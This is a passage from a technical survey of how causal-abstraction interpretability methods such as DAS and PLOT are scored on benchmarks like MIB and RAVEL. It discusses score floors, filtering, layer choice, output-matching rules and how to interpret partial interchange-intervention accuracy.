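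An example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the subject's position contributes 2 to Mary's lead over John and the subject's token contributes 1, for a total lead of 3. The counterfactual input is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Its subject is again the second name, so the position is the same, but the token is now "Mary". Swapping only the subject's token should turn the contribution of 1 into −1 and leave a lead of 2 − 1 = 1, so Mary still wins. Swapping a feature that has nothing to do with the subject would leave the lead at 3, so Mary would win then too, and IIA would count both swaps as successes.

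Squared error distinguishes them. The causal model predicts a lead of 1, so the correct feature has an error of $(1-1)^2=0$ and the irrelevant feature an error of $(3-1)^2=4$. Over a set of pairs $D$ the score is

$$\mathrm{Error}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\Big(\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)-\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\Big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ now stand for the lead in logits that the causal model predicts and the lead that the network produces.

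Lower is better with this score, and it has no upper limit, so it can't be averaged with the IIA scores from other tasks. It also requires the causal model to specify how much position and token each count. School arithmetic determines exactly what happens when a carry changes from 1 to 0, but no similar rule determines that position should count for 2 and token for 1. Researchers have to estimate those weights from the network, so the IOI causal model is partly a summary of measurements on the network it is supposed to explain.

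### The baseline scores

Mueller and colleagues ran the five methods from the first section on these tasks. The table shows the mean IIA over layers, in percent, with the best layer's IIA in parentheses.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Answer token, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 95 (97) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
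| DBM | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 84 (99) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DBM on PCA | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 57 (96) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 73 (90) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 61 (100) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

The full-vector row is a baseline for the others because it involves no search for features. For the answer position on Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector succeeds in 77% of trials at the best layer. DAS, which learns a subspace to swap, reaches 93%, a gain of 16 points. It raises the mean across layers by 33 points, from 44% to 77%. At most layers, then, the vector that encodes the answer position also encodes something else that affects the output, and DAS is much better than the full-vector swap at leaving that unchanged.

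For the answer token, by contrast, the full vector scores 100 at the best layer and DAS scores 97. Late in the network, the vector at the last token presumably contains the chosen letter and little else that affects the next word, so a method gains nothing by isolating the letter. Only the mean over layers clearly separates the methods on this variable.

Scores on RAVEL are lower and closer together. For a city's country on Gemma-2, the mean score is 57 for DAS, 49 for the full vector, and 47 for DBM on principal components. DAS does better on the continent, scoring 75 compared with 48 for the full vector. DAS is the best baseline on most tasks, and sparse autoencoders do no better overall than the network's own coordinates.

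### The missing carry

For the carry on Llama-3.1, DAS clearly improves on the full vector, with a mean score of 54 against 35 and a best-layer score of 65 against 45. Even at the best layer, though, the network's answer with DAS differs from the causal model's in about a third of the trials.

On Gemma-2, every method scores at chance, with means between 29 and 33. Chance is above zero because an intervention that does nothing passes whenever the two sums have the same carry. Even at its best layer, DAS scores no higher than the full vector. Gemma-2 can nevertheless add, since MIB includes a model on a task only if the model can do it.

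Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the low score. Gemma-2 may have no carry variable and add by some method other than the one taught at school, in which case the causal model is wrong and the low score is correct. Or it may store the carry variable non-linearly, so that no linear subspace contains it. The causal model may then be right, and the low score is a failure of the methods. DAS can't tell these explanations apart, because it searches only for linear subspaces and would fail in both cases. It is also possible that the network spreads the carry over several tokens, while each intervention changes only one.

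A non-linear featurizer would be the obvious next thing to try on Gemma-2, and the track's first public competition attracted roughly that kind of method.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, ran a competition on both MIB tracks in 2025. The call opened on May 14, and results were due by August 1 (BlackboxNLP, *Shared Task*, 2025). Entrants could submit twice a week and didn't have to cover every task and network.

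Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods, compared with three teams and eight methods for circuits. The team, led by Lea Hirlimann, modified DAS. Its "nonlinear" method adds a small neural network at the point where DAS combines the base and counterfactual coordinates:

$$\mathbf{h}=\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf{x}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\tanh(W_d\mathbf{h})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of features. The learned matrix $W_u$ maps it to a larger set of numbers, GeLU smoothly suppresses the negative ones, $W_d$ maps the result back to the original size, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. This is meant to let training pick up relationships that no single direction in the vector captures. The "orthogonal" method keeps only the tanh.

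Arad and colleagues compared both with the DAS baseline. Dashes mark combinations that the team didn't enter.

| Variable | Network | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
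| Answer token | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Answer position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Answer token | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

These gains over DAS are significant on RAVEL, where the means rise by 8 to 12 points and the score for country at the best layer rises by as much as 15. On MCQA the means rise by at most four points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 50 test questions, and on the carry there is no gain. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant across tasks and models.

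The team entered nothing for Gemma-2 and didn't try the nonlinear method on the carry, so the competition didn't establish whether Gemma-2 stores a carry nonlinearly.

This may not have been a test of non-linear features. Arad and colleagues write that the nonlinear method uses its added network only during training. If so, the features the benchmark scored were still linear subspaces like those of DAS, and the improvement came from finding better ones. This would also fit with the simpler method doing about as well as the more elaborate one.

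Arad and colleagues nonetheless caution that a sufficiently expressive featurizer can find almost any feature, including one the network doesn't have. They ask for further controls to make sure that the variable is in the network and not in the featurizer. MIB's score doesn't include such a control. It requires a featurizer to be invertible but doesn't limit its complexity.

### The leaderboard and later results

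The leaderboard is public, and the organizers have corrected its code. The change log on Hugging Face lists a fix for ARC entries and another for inconsistent variable names in the causal models for IOI and RAVEL. The organizers kept the leaderboard open for new entries on both tracks after the competition.

The results published for this track in 2026 come from papers that use MIB's tasks to evaluate their own methods. One of them, *From Directions to Regions* (2026), tests a mixture of factor analyzers, which sorts hidden vectors into regions and describes each region by a few directions along which its vectors vary. The experiments cover MCQA and RAVEL on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, at every layer and with the benchmark's default settings. As a control, the paper also fits a single factor analyzer without regions, which scored the same as the mixture on RAVEL. The paper argues that regions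 become necessary with far more data, on the order of 100 million hidden vectors, but MIB's RAVEL task could not show a benefit from them.

*PLOT* (2026) reuses the MCQA task on Gemma-2 but changes the scoring. It tests each feature separately on sensitive pairs, where the swap should change the variable, and on invariant pairs, where it should not. Its main accuracies are equally weighted averages over these test sets.

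The newest scores, from November 2026, come from Muratore and Mathis, whose method learns what to swap from a short program that specifies the desired output. At its best layer, the method matches or beats the published DAS scores in all but two combinations in their main comparison, and trails by about one point in those two. On RAVEL, it trails DAS throughout. For the carry, its mean score across layers is 38 on Gemma-2, compared with 31 for DAS, and 52 on Llama-3.1, compared with 54 for DAS.

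Muratore and Mathis also checked how much of their advantage came from the method itself. The published baselines had trained only on MIB's own curated pairs and with fewer updates. When they gave DAS the same amount of data and training as their method, the two performed about equally well. The DAS scores in the baseline table are therefore lower than DAS can reach, and a new method can beat them just by training for longer. The shared task's gains on RAVEL may also come partly from differences in data or training, since they were measured against the published DAS figures.

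## How far do the test pairs and the averaging decide the score?

The same feature can get different scores depending on the input pairs in the test set, the handling of the network's own mistakes, the choice of layer and the rule for comparing outputs. Some of these choices change scores by more than the differences between methods.

### A feature that does nothing

Suppose a method proposes an empty feature, one with no coordinates. Swapping it copies nothing, so the network always gives its ordinary answer. On RAVEL, that answer counts as right when the prompt asks about an attribute other than the target, and wrong when it asks about the target. If the network answers every prompt correctly and the two entities never share a value, the empty feature has an Iso score of 100%, a Cause score of 0% and a Disentangle score of 50%.

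In practice, Iso would be slightly below 1 because the network makes some mistakes. The accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for Llama2-7B on the filtered data average 95.4% over the five entity types. If Iso were at that level, the empty feature would score 47.7%, well above the published Entity-setting scores for PCA (39.5) and the full vector (40.5) and about a point below the sparse autoencoder (48.6). With a perfect Iso score, it would beat all three. The true figure may lie in between, since a few nearly inert features in the published results have Iso scores of about 98.

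DBM's feature for the size of physical objects has an Iso score of 98.0 and a Cause score of 2.0, which average to a Disentangle score of 50. PCA's feature for size produces the expected change in 50.5% of trials, but its Iso score is 27.7, so it averages 39.1. RAVEL therefore ranks a feature that almost never produces the expected change above one that produces it about half the time. Huang and colleagues also tuned each method for the highest Disentangle score on validation data, which can favor settings that do very little.

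The full vector can't score above 50 either, apart from pairs in which the two entities share a value. A full-vector swap is the same whichever attribute is the target. After the swap, a prompt about a city's language may still give the base city's language, which would count towards Iso, or it may give the counterfactual city's, which would count towards Cause. It can't give both. Let $p_B$ be the share of prompts about attribute $B$ that give the counterfactual entity's value after the swap, and $q_B$ the share that still give the base entity's value. Averaged over all $k$ attributes,

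$$\mathrm{Disentangle}=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{B}(p_B+q_B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}$$

The same limit applies to any method that proposes a single feature for all attributes, so a method can score up to 50 without separating the attributes at all. Multi-task DAS scores 60.1 in the Entity setting, about a fifth of the way from 50 to a perfect score. The full vector scores 40.5, so $p_B$ and $q_B$ add up to about 81% on average, and the network gives neither entity's value in roughly a fifth of trials.

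### The same floor in MIB

MIB uses plain IIA, which counts an empty feature as successful whenever the causal model predicts no change and the network's ordinary answer is correct. An empty feature's score is therefore roughly the share of test pairs for which the causal model predicts no change, and this share differs between tasks.

The multiple-choice task has three kinds of counterfactual input. One reorders the colors, one replaces the letters and one does both. *PLOT* illustrates them with a question about a yellow banana. The choices are A. red, B. blue, C. yellow and D. green, so the correct answer is C. The table shows what the causal model predicts after each swap.

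| Change to the question | Counterfactual input's own answer | After swapping the answer position | After swapping the answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors reordered | B | B | B |
| Letters replaced | P | C | P |
| Both | T | B | T |

An empty feature always gives C. It succeeds as a feature for the answer position when only the letters change, and it never succeeds as a feature for the answer token. If the three kinds of pair count equally, the floor is about 33% for the position and 0% for the token. (Reordering may sometimes leave the correct color where it was, which would raise both floors slightly.)

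On Gemma-2, the full vector's mean score over layers is 44 for the answer position and 61 for the answer token. The first is only 11 points better than doing nothing, and the second is 61 points better.

For the carry in addition, random pairs would give a floor of about 50%. Two random ones digits sum to 10 or more in 45 of 100 cases, so two random sums have the same carry with probability $0.45^2+0.55^2=0.505$. But the methods in MIB have mean scores of only about 30% on Gemma-2, although DBM could have reached the floor by leaving its mask empty. The test set therefore presumably contains more pairs with different carries than random sampling would produce. If half of the pairs were random and the rest always changed the carry, the floor would be 25%, or 34% if two thirds were random.

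On MIB's RAVEL task, an empty feature's score depends on how often the prompts ask for the target attribute. If they ask for the continent, country and language equally often, an empty feature succeeds in about two thirds of trials. If half of them ask for the target, it succeeds in about half. DAS has a mean score of 57 for the country on Gemma-2, which would be about ten points below an empty feature in the first case and seven points above it in the second. The second case seems more likely, because DBM can select an empty feature, and DBM on principal components scored 47, which is much closer to 50 than to 67.

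### Separate scores for the two kinds of pair

*PLOT* criticizes earlier work, including MIB, for mixing sensitive and invariant pairs in one test set. A method that finds nothing can get a perfect score on the invariant pairs, so a method may have a high average even if it fails on the sensitive ones.

An empty feature would score 87.5% on some of the paper's own test pairs for binary addition. A small network adds two four-bit numbers, and one of the causal variables is the carry out of the lowest bit, which is 1 only if both lowest bits are 1. In these pairs, the counterfactual input flips one of the eight input bits. Six of the flips can't affect that carry, and each of the other two affects it only when its partner bit is 1. On average, one flip in eight changes the carry, and the empty feature gets only those pairs wrong.

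*PLOT* therefore gives each kind its own test set. It uses these sets to evaluate a new method, also called PLOT, which looks for parts of the network that, when swapped, affect the output much as swapping a causal variable does. The method records how the output changes under each swap, then matches variables to network parts with optimal transport, a technique that pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It then tunes how many of the matched parts to use and how strongly to change them.

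One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. When the two kinds of test pair were scored separately, PLOT and DAS each averaged at least 99% on both kinds, for both variables, over ten runs. These scores are reassuring because an empty feature would have scored 0 on half of the test sets. PLOT took about 4 seconds, and DAS took 184.

For binary addition, the paper gives only the equally weighted average of accuracy on the two kinds of test pair. DAS reached 99.1%, and the simplest version of PLOT reached 76.7%. A score of 76.7% could come from a feature that misses almost half of the changes but never causes an unwanted one, or from one that gets 90% of the changes right but wrongly changes the answer on more than a third of the invariant pairs. The average also still has a floor of 50%.

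The multiple-choice experiment on Gemma-2 instead uses only sensitive pairs, 200 for each variable, so an empty feature scores close to 0. This exposed a complete failure by one version of the matching step, which chose layer 6 for the answer position in all five runs. Swapping the full vector there succeeded in none of the trials used to choose between layers. If that swap had no effect, it would have scored about 50% on a test set with equal numbers of sensitive and invariant pairs.

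If the invariant pairs are left out, a feature can transfer too much without penalty. The table above shows that when only the colors are reordered, a feature carrying the answer token also succeeds as a feature for the position. Pairs that change both the colors and the letters can reveal this mistake, because the correct output is B and the answer-token feature would give T.

### Leaving out wrong answers

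Both RAVEL and *PLOT* filter their data by whether the network answers correctly. RAVEL selects whole entities and templates by the network's average accuracy on them. For the multiple-choice task, *PLOT* keeps a pair only if Gemma-2 answers both the base and the counterfactual input correctly.

Filtering keeps the network's own mistakes out of a feature's score. Suppose a network is right 75% of the time, the minimum for inclusion in MIB. An empty feature would score about 75% on unfiltered invariant pairs and 100% on filtered ones.

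However, the filtered score covers less of the network's behavior. If that network's mistakes on the two inputs were independent, it would answer both correctly in only 56% of pairs. A perfect score on those pairs would not establish how the network produces its answers on the remaining 44%, and a causal model that is always correct can't explain the network's errors. These errors might come from the same mechanism when one of its steps fails, or from a cruder method that the network uses for difficult inputs, but the filter removes the cases that could distinguish these explanations.

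Filtering may also make the remaining inputs unrepresentative. The cities on which Llama2-7B is most accurate are presumably well known, and the network may store their attributes differently from those of obscure towns. Researchers who filter could at least report how many pairs they discarded and the score on the unfiltered data.

### One layer or all of them

The full vector scores 100 for the answer token at its best layer in Gemma-2. After the final layer, the network's next word depends only on the residual stream at the last token. If that whole vector is replaced with the one from the counterfactual input, the network gives its answer to the counterfactual input. The causal model predicts the same answer when the answer token is swapped in every row of the table above, so IIA is 100% for any network that answers the questions correctly.

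This result shows that everything the network needs for its answer has reached the last token by that layer. It doesn't show that the answer token occupies a separate part of the vector, or how the network worked out the answer. The same swap would score only about 33% for the answer position, because the two predictions agree only when the letters stay the same.

Before the first layer, the vector at the last token contains only that token. Every prompt in this task ends in the same way, so swapping the vector changes nothing and the score is at its lowest. *PLOT* swapped the full vector at selected layers of Gemma-2. The answer token scored between 96.5% and 98.5% at layer 24, while the position scored highest at layer 17 or 19, depending on the run, with between 68.5% and 77.5%. These results are consistent with a network that first finds the position of the matching color and then converts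 it into a letter.

A mean over all layers hides how the scores change between these stages. In RAVEL, the country feature found by multi-task DAS already has a fairly high Cause score at layer 8 of Llama2-7B, but its Iso score rises from about 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher would conclude from layer 8 alone that the network stores the country together with other attributes, but from layer 16 that it mostly separates them.

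Reporting only the best layer has a different drawback, because the highest of 26 scores is partly due to luck, especially when each comes from a small test set. The scores at neighboring layers are correlated, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. *PLOT* deals with this by choosing the layer and other settings on one set of pairs and reporting the score on another. A search over token positions needs the same precaution, since every additional position is another chance to find a high score. RAVEL avoided searching over positions by testing only the entity's last token.

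Even a properly run search may not identify a unique location. Two versions of PLOT both averaged 76.4% for the answer position. In the only run whose selected features the paper lists, one version used 705 dimensions spread over five layers and the other used 141 dimensions at layer 17. The residual stream carries information into later layers, so the same information can be available in many places. A high score at layer 17 is therefore evidence that the answer position is available there, but not that it is stored only there.

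PLOT's scores also involve a looser intervention than the one in the IIA formula. The method can multiply the difference between the base and counterfactual values by a tuned strength. For the multiple-choice task, this strength could be as high as 30, with at most five parts used. Some of these settings would push a feature well past its value on the counterfactual input.

### What counts as the right output

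Researchers differ on what counts as an intervention producing the predicted answer. According to *PLOT*, MIB's code accepts a multiple-choice answer if the expected letter, preceded by a space, appears anywhere in the network's generated text, so " A box" would count as the answer A. *PLOT* calls this rule "too relaxed" and requires the network's most probable token to be exactly the right letter, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The same intervention can succeed under one rule and fail under the other, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable.

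RAVEL needs some tolerance because several of its attributes have no single correct wording. Huang and colleagues accepted latitudes and longitudes within two degrees of the true value, allowed variations in how the network writes a verb's pronunciation, and checked definitions and job duties by hand. If the two-degree rule also applies after an intervention, an unchanged latitude can count as a successful change when the two cities are at similar latitudes, which would raise the floor for the Cause score.

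A graded measure uses the probabilities instead of only the top answer. In 17+25, for example, swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. Swapping one feature might give 32 a probability of 46% and 42 a probability of 45%, while swapping another gives 45% for 32 and 46% for 42. The two swaps have almost the same effect, but only the first succeeds under exact match. But a graded measure can reward a feature that slightly raises the probability of the expected answer in every trial and never changes the model's answer.

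The measure also has to record the direction of the change. In one experiment, *PLOT* matched features to variables using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved but not which answer they moved towards. When PLOT searched all layers at once in the network's own coordinates, the features it found this way had an IIA of 0.85%, while those found with a measure that tracked individual letters had an IIA of 59.6%. This is likely because many swaps disrupt the output without producing the right answer. When PLOT first chose a layer by testing candidates for IIA, the divergence did slightly better than the letter-based measure, with 86.2% against 83.3%.

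### Baselines that make a score readable

Mueller and colleagues use the full vector as their naive baseline. Adding an empty feature as a second baseline would show how much of the score requires no intervention. Both baselines take little compute and should use the same pairs, layer and output rule as the method under test.

With a floor and a ceiling, researchers can convert a score into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

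$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For the answer position on Gemma-2, rescaling the scores between a floor of 33% and a ceiling of 100% lowers DAS's mean from 77% to 66% and the full vector's mean from 44% to 16%. No method could reach the 100% ceiling at layers where the network hasn't yet computed the position, so the adjusted mean understates how well DAS does at layers where the variable is available. An adjusted score for a single layer is easier to interpret.

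A random subspace of the same size as the proposed feature is another useful comparison, like the random rotations in the Alpaca study. It controls for the size of the intervention but not for the training of the featurizer. Running the same search on a network with random weights can control for that.

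## What does a partial score say about the network?

Causal abstraction holds only if the network and the causal model agree on every swap, but benchmarks report percentages. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to read a score of 70%. The causal model could be mostly right, or it could be a misleading account of what the network does.

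A score of 70% means the causal model has a 70% chance of predicting the network's output on a pair drawn at random from the same kind of test set. Any further conclusion about the network depends on which trials fail.

### From exact to approximate abstraction

Scientists often use causal models that are only roughly right. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the behavior of individual molecules and is slightly wrong about real gases, but it is still useful for predicting and controlling them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, defined how far such a model is from the system it describes. If both models take the same inputs, their distance is

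$$d_\tau(\mathcal{N},\mathcal{H})=\max_{i,\,b}\;d\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(b)\big),\;\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(b)\Big)$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the detailed system $\mathcal{N}$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the causal model $\mathcal{H}$. The map $\tau$ translates a state of the detailed system into the causal model's variables, and $d$ measures the distance between two states of those variables. The causal model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most $\alpha$. Exact abstraction is the case $\alpha=0$.

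Geiger and colleagues generalized this in *Causal Abstraction*. Their version lets a researcher choose a function that compares two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. The researcher can also set a cutoff that the number has to pass.

In one of their examples, a causal model adds only multiples of ten. Given 17+25, it rounds both numbers down and returns 10+20=30, whereas the true sum, rounded down, is 40. The causal model is off by 10 whenever the ones digits produce a carry, which happens in 45 of 100 cases, and is otherwise right, so its average error is 4.5. For the same two models, the error would be 10 if the statistic were the maximum instead of the average, and the score would be 55% if the comparison counted exact matches.

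The general definition becomes IIA if the comparison is an exact match of outputs, the distribution is the test set's mix of pairs, and the statistic is the average. It becomes MIB's score for indirect object identification if the comparison is instead the squared difference between logits. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because it depends on which variables a researcher cares about. A researcher who cares about a causal model's intermediate steps could compare those too, whereas IIA compares only outputs.

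Researchers also have to choose which exact relation a partial score approximates. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that researchers have defined several closely related kinds of abstraction and don't agree on when to use each. Lorenz and Tull add a stronger kind, in which each mechanism of the causal model has to correspond to a part of the detailed system.

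### Average and worst case

If each comparison can only give 0 or 1, the worst case can't serve as a graded score, because one mismatch in a million trials gives the same maximum distance as a million mismatches. A benchmark that counts exact matches therefore has to average over trials.

Beckers and colleagues moved away from the worst case for a different reason. A thermostat set to 70°F could in principle reach that average temperature by superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest. Heaters don't work that way, so this possibility doesn't count against a model of how thermostats affect comfort. Beckers and colleagues therefore defined a version that averages over the inputs and over the ways of carrying out an intervention, weighting each way by how likely it is. Their version still takes the worst case over the interventions on the causal model.

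There are thousands of ways to set the carry to 0, one for each counterfactual input without a carry. Suppose setting the carry to 1 succeeds in 95% of trials and setting it to 0 succeeds in 45%. If both are equally common, IIA is 70%. The version that Beckers and colleagues propose would instead be based on the 45%, which would show that the causal model is unreliable when the carry is set to 0.

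### The 81.25% network

The small AND network from the first section has an IIA of 81.25%, but this average doesn't show how its failures are distributed. Three of the six failures come from swapping the first variable. The table shows the four trials of that swap in which the causal model predicts True. The network outputs True only if the sum exceeds 1.

| Base | Counterfactual | $h_1$ (swapped in) | $h_2$ (kept) | Sum | Network's output |
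|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | False |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | False |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | False |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |

In the other 12 trials for this variable, both models output False. Swapping the second variable gives the same counts.

A network that always answered False would score 75% on the same 32 trials, only about six points below this network's 81.25%. The only success in the table is a swap of an input with itself, which changes nothing. Whenever the causal model predicts True from two different inputs, the network outputs False. Setting a variable to false succeeds in all eight trials, and setting it to true succeeds in five of eight, so the worst-case accuracy over the causal model's interventions is 62.5%.

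But the causal model is also nearly right. Each hidden number depends mostly on one input and only slightly on the other, and the failed sums are at or just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would make all 32 trials succeed without changing the network's answers to the four inputs. In the 2022 paper that introduced this network, Geiger and colleagues raised its IIA to 100% with a single training update.

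They also argue there that the higher the IIA, the more justified a researcher is in reasoning about the causal model in place of the network. That is reasonable for predictions about randomly chosen swaps, but it can be badly wrong for a particular prediction. Here, someone who relied on the causal model would be wrong every time the causal model combined two different inputs to get True.

### Different networks, same score

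An alignment can score 64% because the causal model is exact on 80% of inputs and useless on the rest. Ten inputs make 100 ordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself. If the abstraction is exact on eight inputs and fails whenever either of the other two is involved, $8\times 8=64$ pairs succeed. (If the network answers the other two inputs correctly, swapping each with itself also succeeds, and the score is 66%.) In general, an abstraction that is exact on a share $p$ of the inputs and fails whenever any other input is involved scores $p^2$.

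The 36 failures could also be scattered over the pairs without any pattern. They wouldn't be strictly random, since repeating a trial gives the same result, but they might depend on small leaks between features and on thin margins, as in the AND network. The causal model would then be only a rough description of the network's computation on nearly all inputs.

A partial score may also mean that the network uses a different algorithm whose predictions usually agree with those of the causal model. In that case, the failures occur exactly where the predictions differ, and a better causal model would remove them. The midpoint model in the Alpaca study may be an example.

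Finally, the network may use the hypothesized variable but sometimes compute it wrongly. If it computes the variable wrongly on 36 of 100 inputs, a swap from any of those inputs transfers the wrong value and fails. A swap into one of them succeeds if the new value is correct, because it overwrites the error. IIA is again 64%, but here success depends only on the counterfactual input.

A researcher who records the result for each pair can often tell these cases apart. Benchmarks publish only the average.

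### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction is exact

Before IIA, researchers measured partial success by the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used templates to generate sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", and their causal model first worked out the relation between matching phrases. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a hard test set right and partly realized the causal model's structure, while a simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

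Pîslar and colleagues call this measure too rigid because a single failed swap breaks the relation. In the AND network, (0, 0) can be swapped with any other input without a failure, but every pair among the other three inputs has at least one failure. The largest exact set therefore contains two of the four inputs, even though IIA is above 80%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) revives the idea with a looser standard. It discards inputs that the network gets wrong and finds an alignment with a method such as DAS. It then draws a graph in which each input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if swaps in both directions succeed for every variable. An exact set is a clique, a group in which every point is connected to every other. Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, so the method starts from the ten best-connected inputs and greedily grows a group, or "bucket", in which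 at least 98% of the possible lines are present. It then trains a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The size of the largest set of inputs among which every swap succeeds helps show whether the failures follow a pattern. With 1,000 inputs and an IIA of 64%, that set would contain only about a dozen inputs if swaps failed at random, by a standard estimate for random graphs. It would contain 800 if the abstraction were exact on 80% of the inputs.

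The first experiment used GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each state whether two symbols in the input are the same or different. The network was right on 99.7% of the test set. The initial causal model had a single variable, the final answer. At one early location, DAS found a feature for that variable with an IIA of about 0.78.

In the main bucket, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer was the same as C. In the rest of the inputs, "A and B" was true. This suggested that the feature carried only C. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, such a feature has an IIA of about 81%, which supports this interpretation because it is close to what DAS found. The causal model was therefore missing a variable. The researchers added "A and B", applied the method again and found that this variable could be split into its two parts. They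 concluded that the network evaluates the expression as written and doesn't use the equivalent form "(A or C) and (B or C)".

The second experiment tested how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds an item in a list. Each prompt describes ten people filling containers with liquids, then asks a question such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the network stores the position of the relevant group in the list. Swaps in both directions succeeded for only 24% of input pairs. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three groups and the last one, and the bucketing method separated these from questions about the six in between. Earlier researchers had already found this pattern by checking each position. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

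The third experiment used RAVEL. On Llama-3.1-8B, multi-task DAS found a subspace for the language of a city, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. About 10% of pairs could be swapped successfully in both directions. This figure would be about 2% if the two directions were independent, so the failures had a pattern. The buckets consisted mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, and each bucket had an IIA of around 98%.

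The 98% is no evidence that the subspace carries any information about language. An empty feature would also pass almost every trial in a bucket where all the cities have the same language, and it would fail whenever the two cities had different languages, as this feature mostly did. That explanation is simpler than the one in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which interprets the result as a feature that separates a few large languages and loses the finer distinctions.

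The same problem affects one of the buckets in the logic task. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap within that bucket should change it. The bucket of list positions provides much better evidence because it contains four positions. If these are equally common, a feature that did nothing would pass only about a quarter of the trials. An exact set of inputs therefore supports an alignment only if the variable takes different values within the set and the output depends on them.

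Choosing a subset for its high score also inflates the score on that subset. Testing the classifiers on new inputs guards against this, which is an advantage over reporting the largest clique. The method still needs a starting hypothesis, and its experiments mostly concern one variable at a time.

### Combining causal models

A researcher can combine causal models that are exact on different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and looked for several possible intermediate values. The network might keep X, Y and Z separate, add two of them first, or add all three at once.

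DAS could find each number separately through layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative causal model fit perfectly, although X+Y did better than Y+Z or X+Z, probably because GPT-2 can't yet use Z when it processes Y.

The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including those where the network could not yet have added anything. A large enough subspace can hold all three numbers, and swapping them together changes the answer exactly as swapping their total would. Pîslar and colleagues call the total-only model "trivial" because it specifies no intermediate steps. A perfect score for it reveals almost nothing about how the network adds.

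Their combined causal model assigns each input to one of several simpler models. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model otherwise. They measure faithfulness by IIA and strength by the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A greedy search assigns as many inputs as possible to each informative model while keeping its IIA above a chosen level.

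At layer 7, the combined models covered more inputs than any single model when the required IIA was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single models already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

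These results make a partial score easier to interpret because they distinguish an IIA of 80% on all inputs from an IIA of 100% on half of them. But "100% on 75% of inputs" doesn't cover every swap among those inputs, because the search checks each causal model only on swaps between inputs assigned to that model. If two models covered 50% and 25% of the inputs, those swaps would make up $0.5^2+0.25^2$, or about 31%, of all ordered pairs. The measure of strength also doesn't check whether the variable changes within a group. And the search selects inputs one by one without having to find a rule that describes them, so the resulting list doesn't by itself explain when the network switches between models.

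### Can a less accurate causal model explain more?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a causal model that fails some trials may be a better explanation than one that fails none, even though each failure lowers its score. They start from a common view in philosophy that something can represent a fact only if it can also misrepresent it.

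In one thought experiment, a network decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The causal model first determines whether the objects in each pair match. The network follows this model except on one pair of different faces. That pair puts the network in the state that normally means "same", and it then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces as matching, and that this explains the error.

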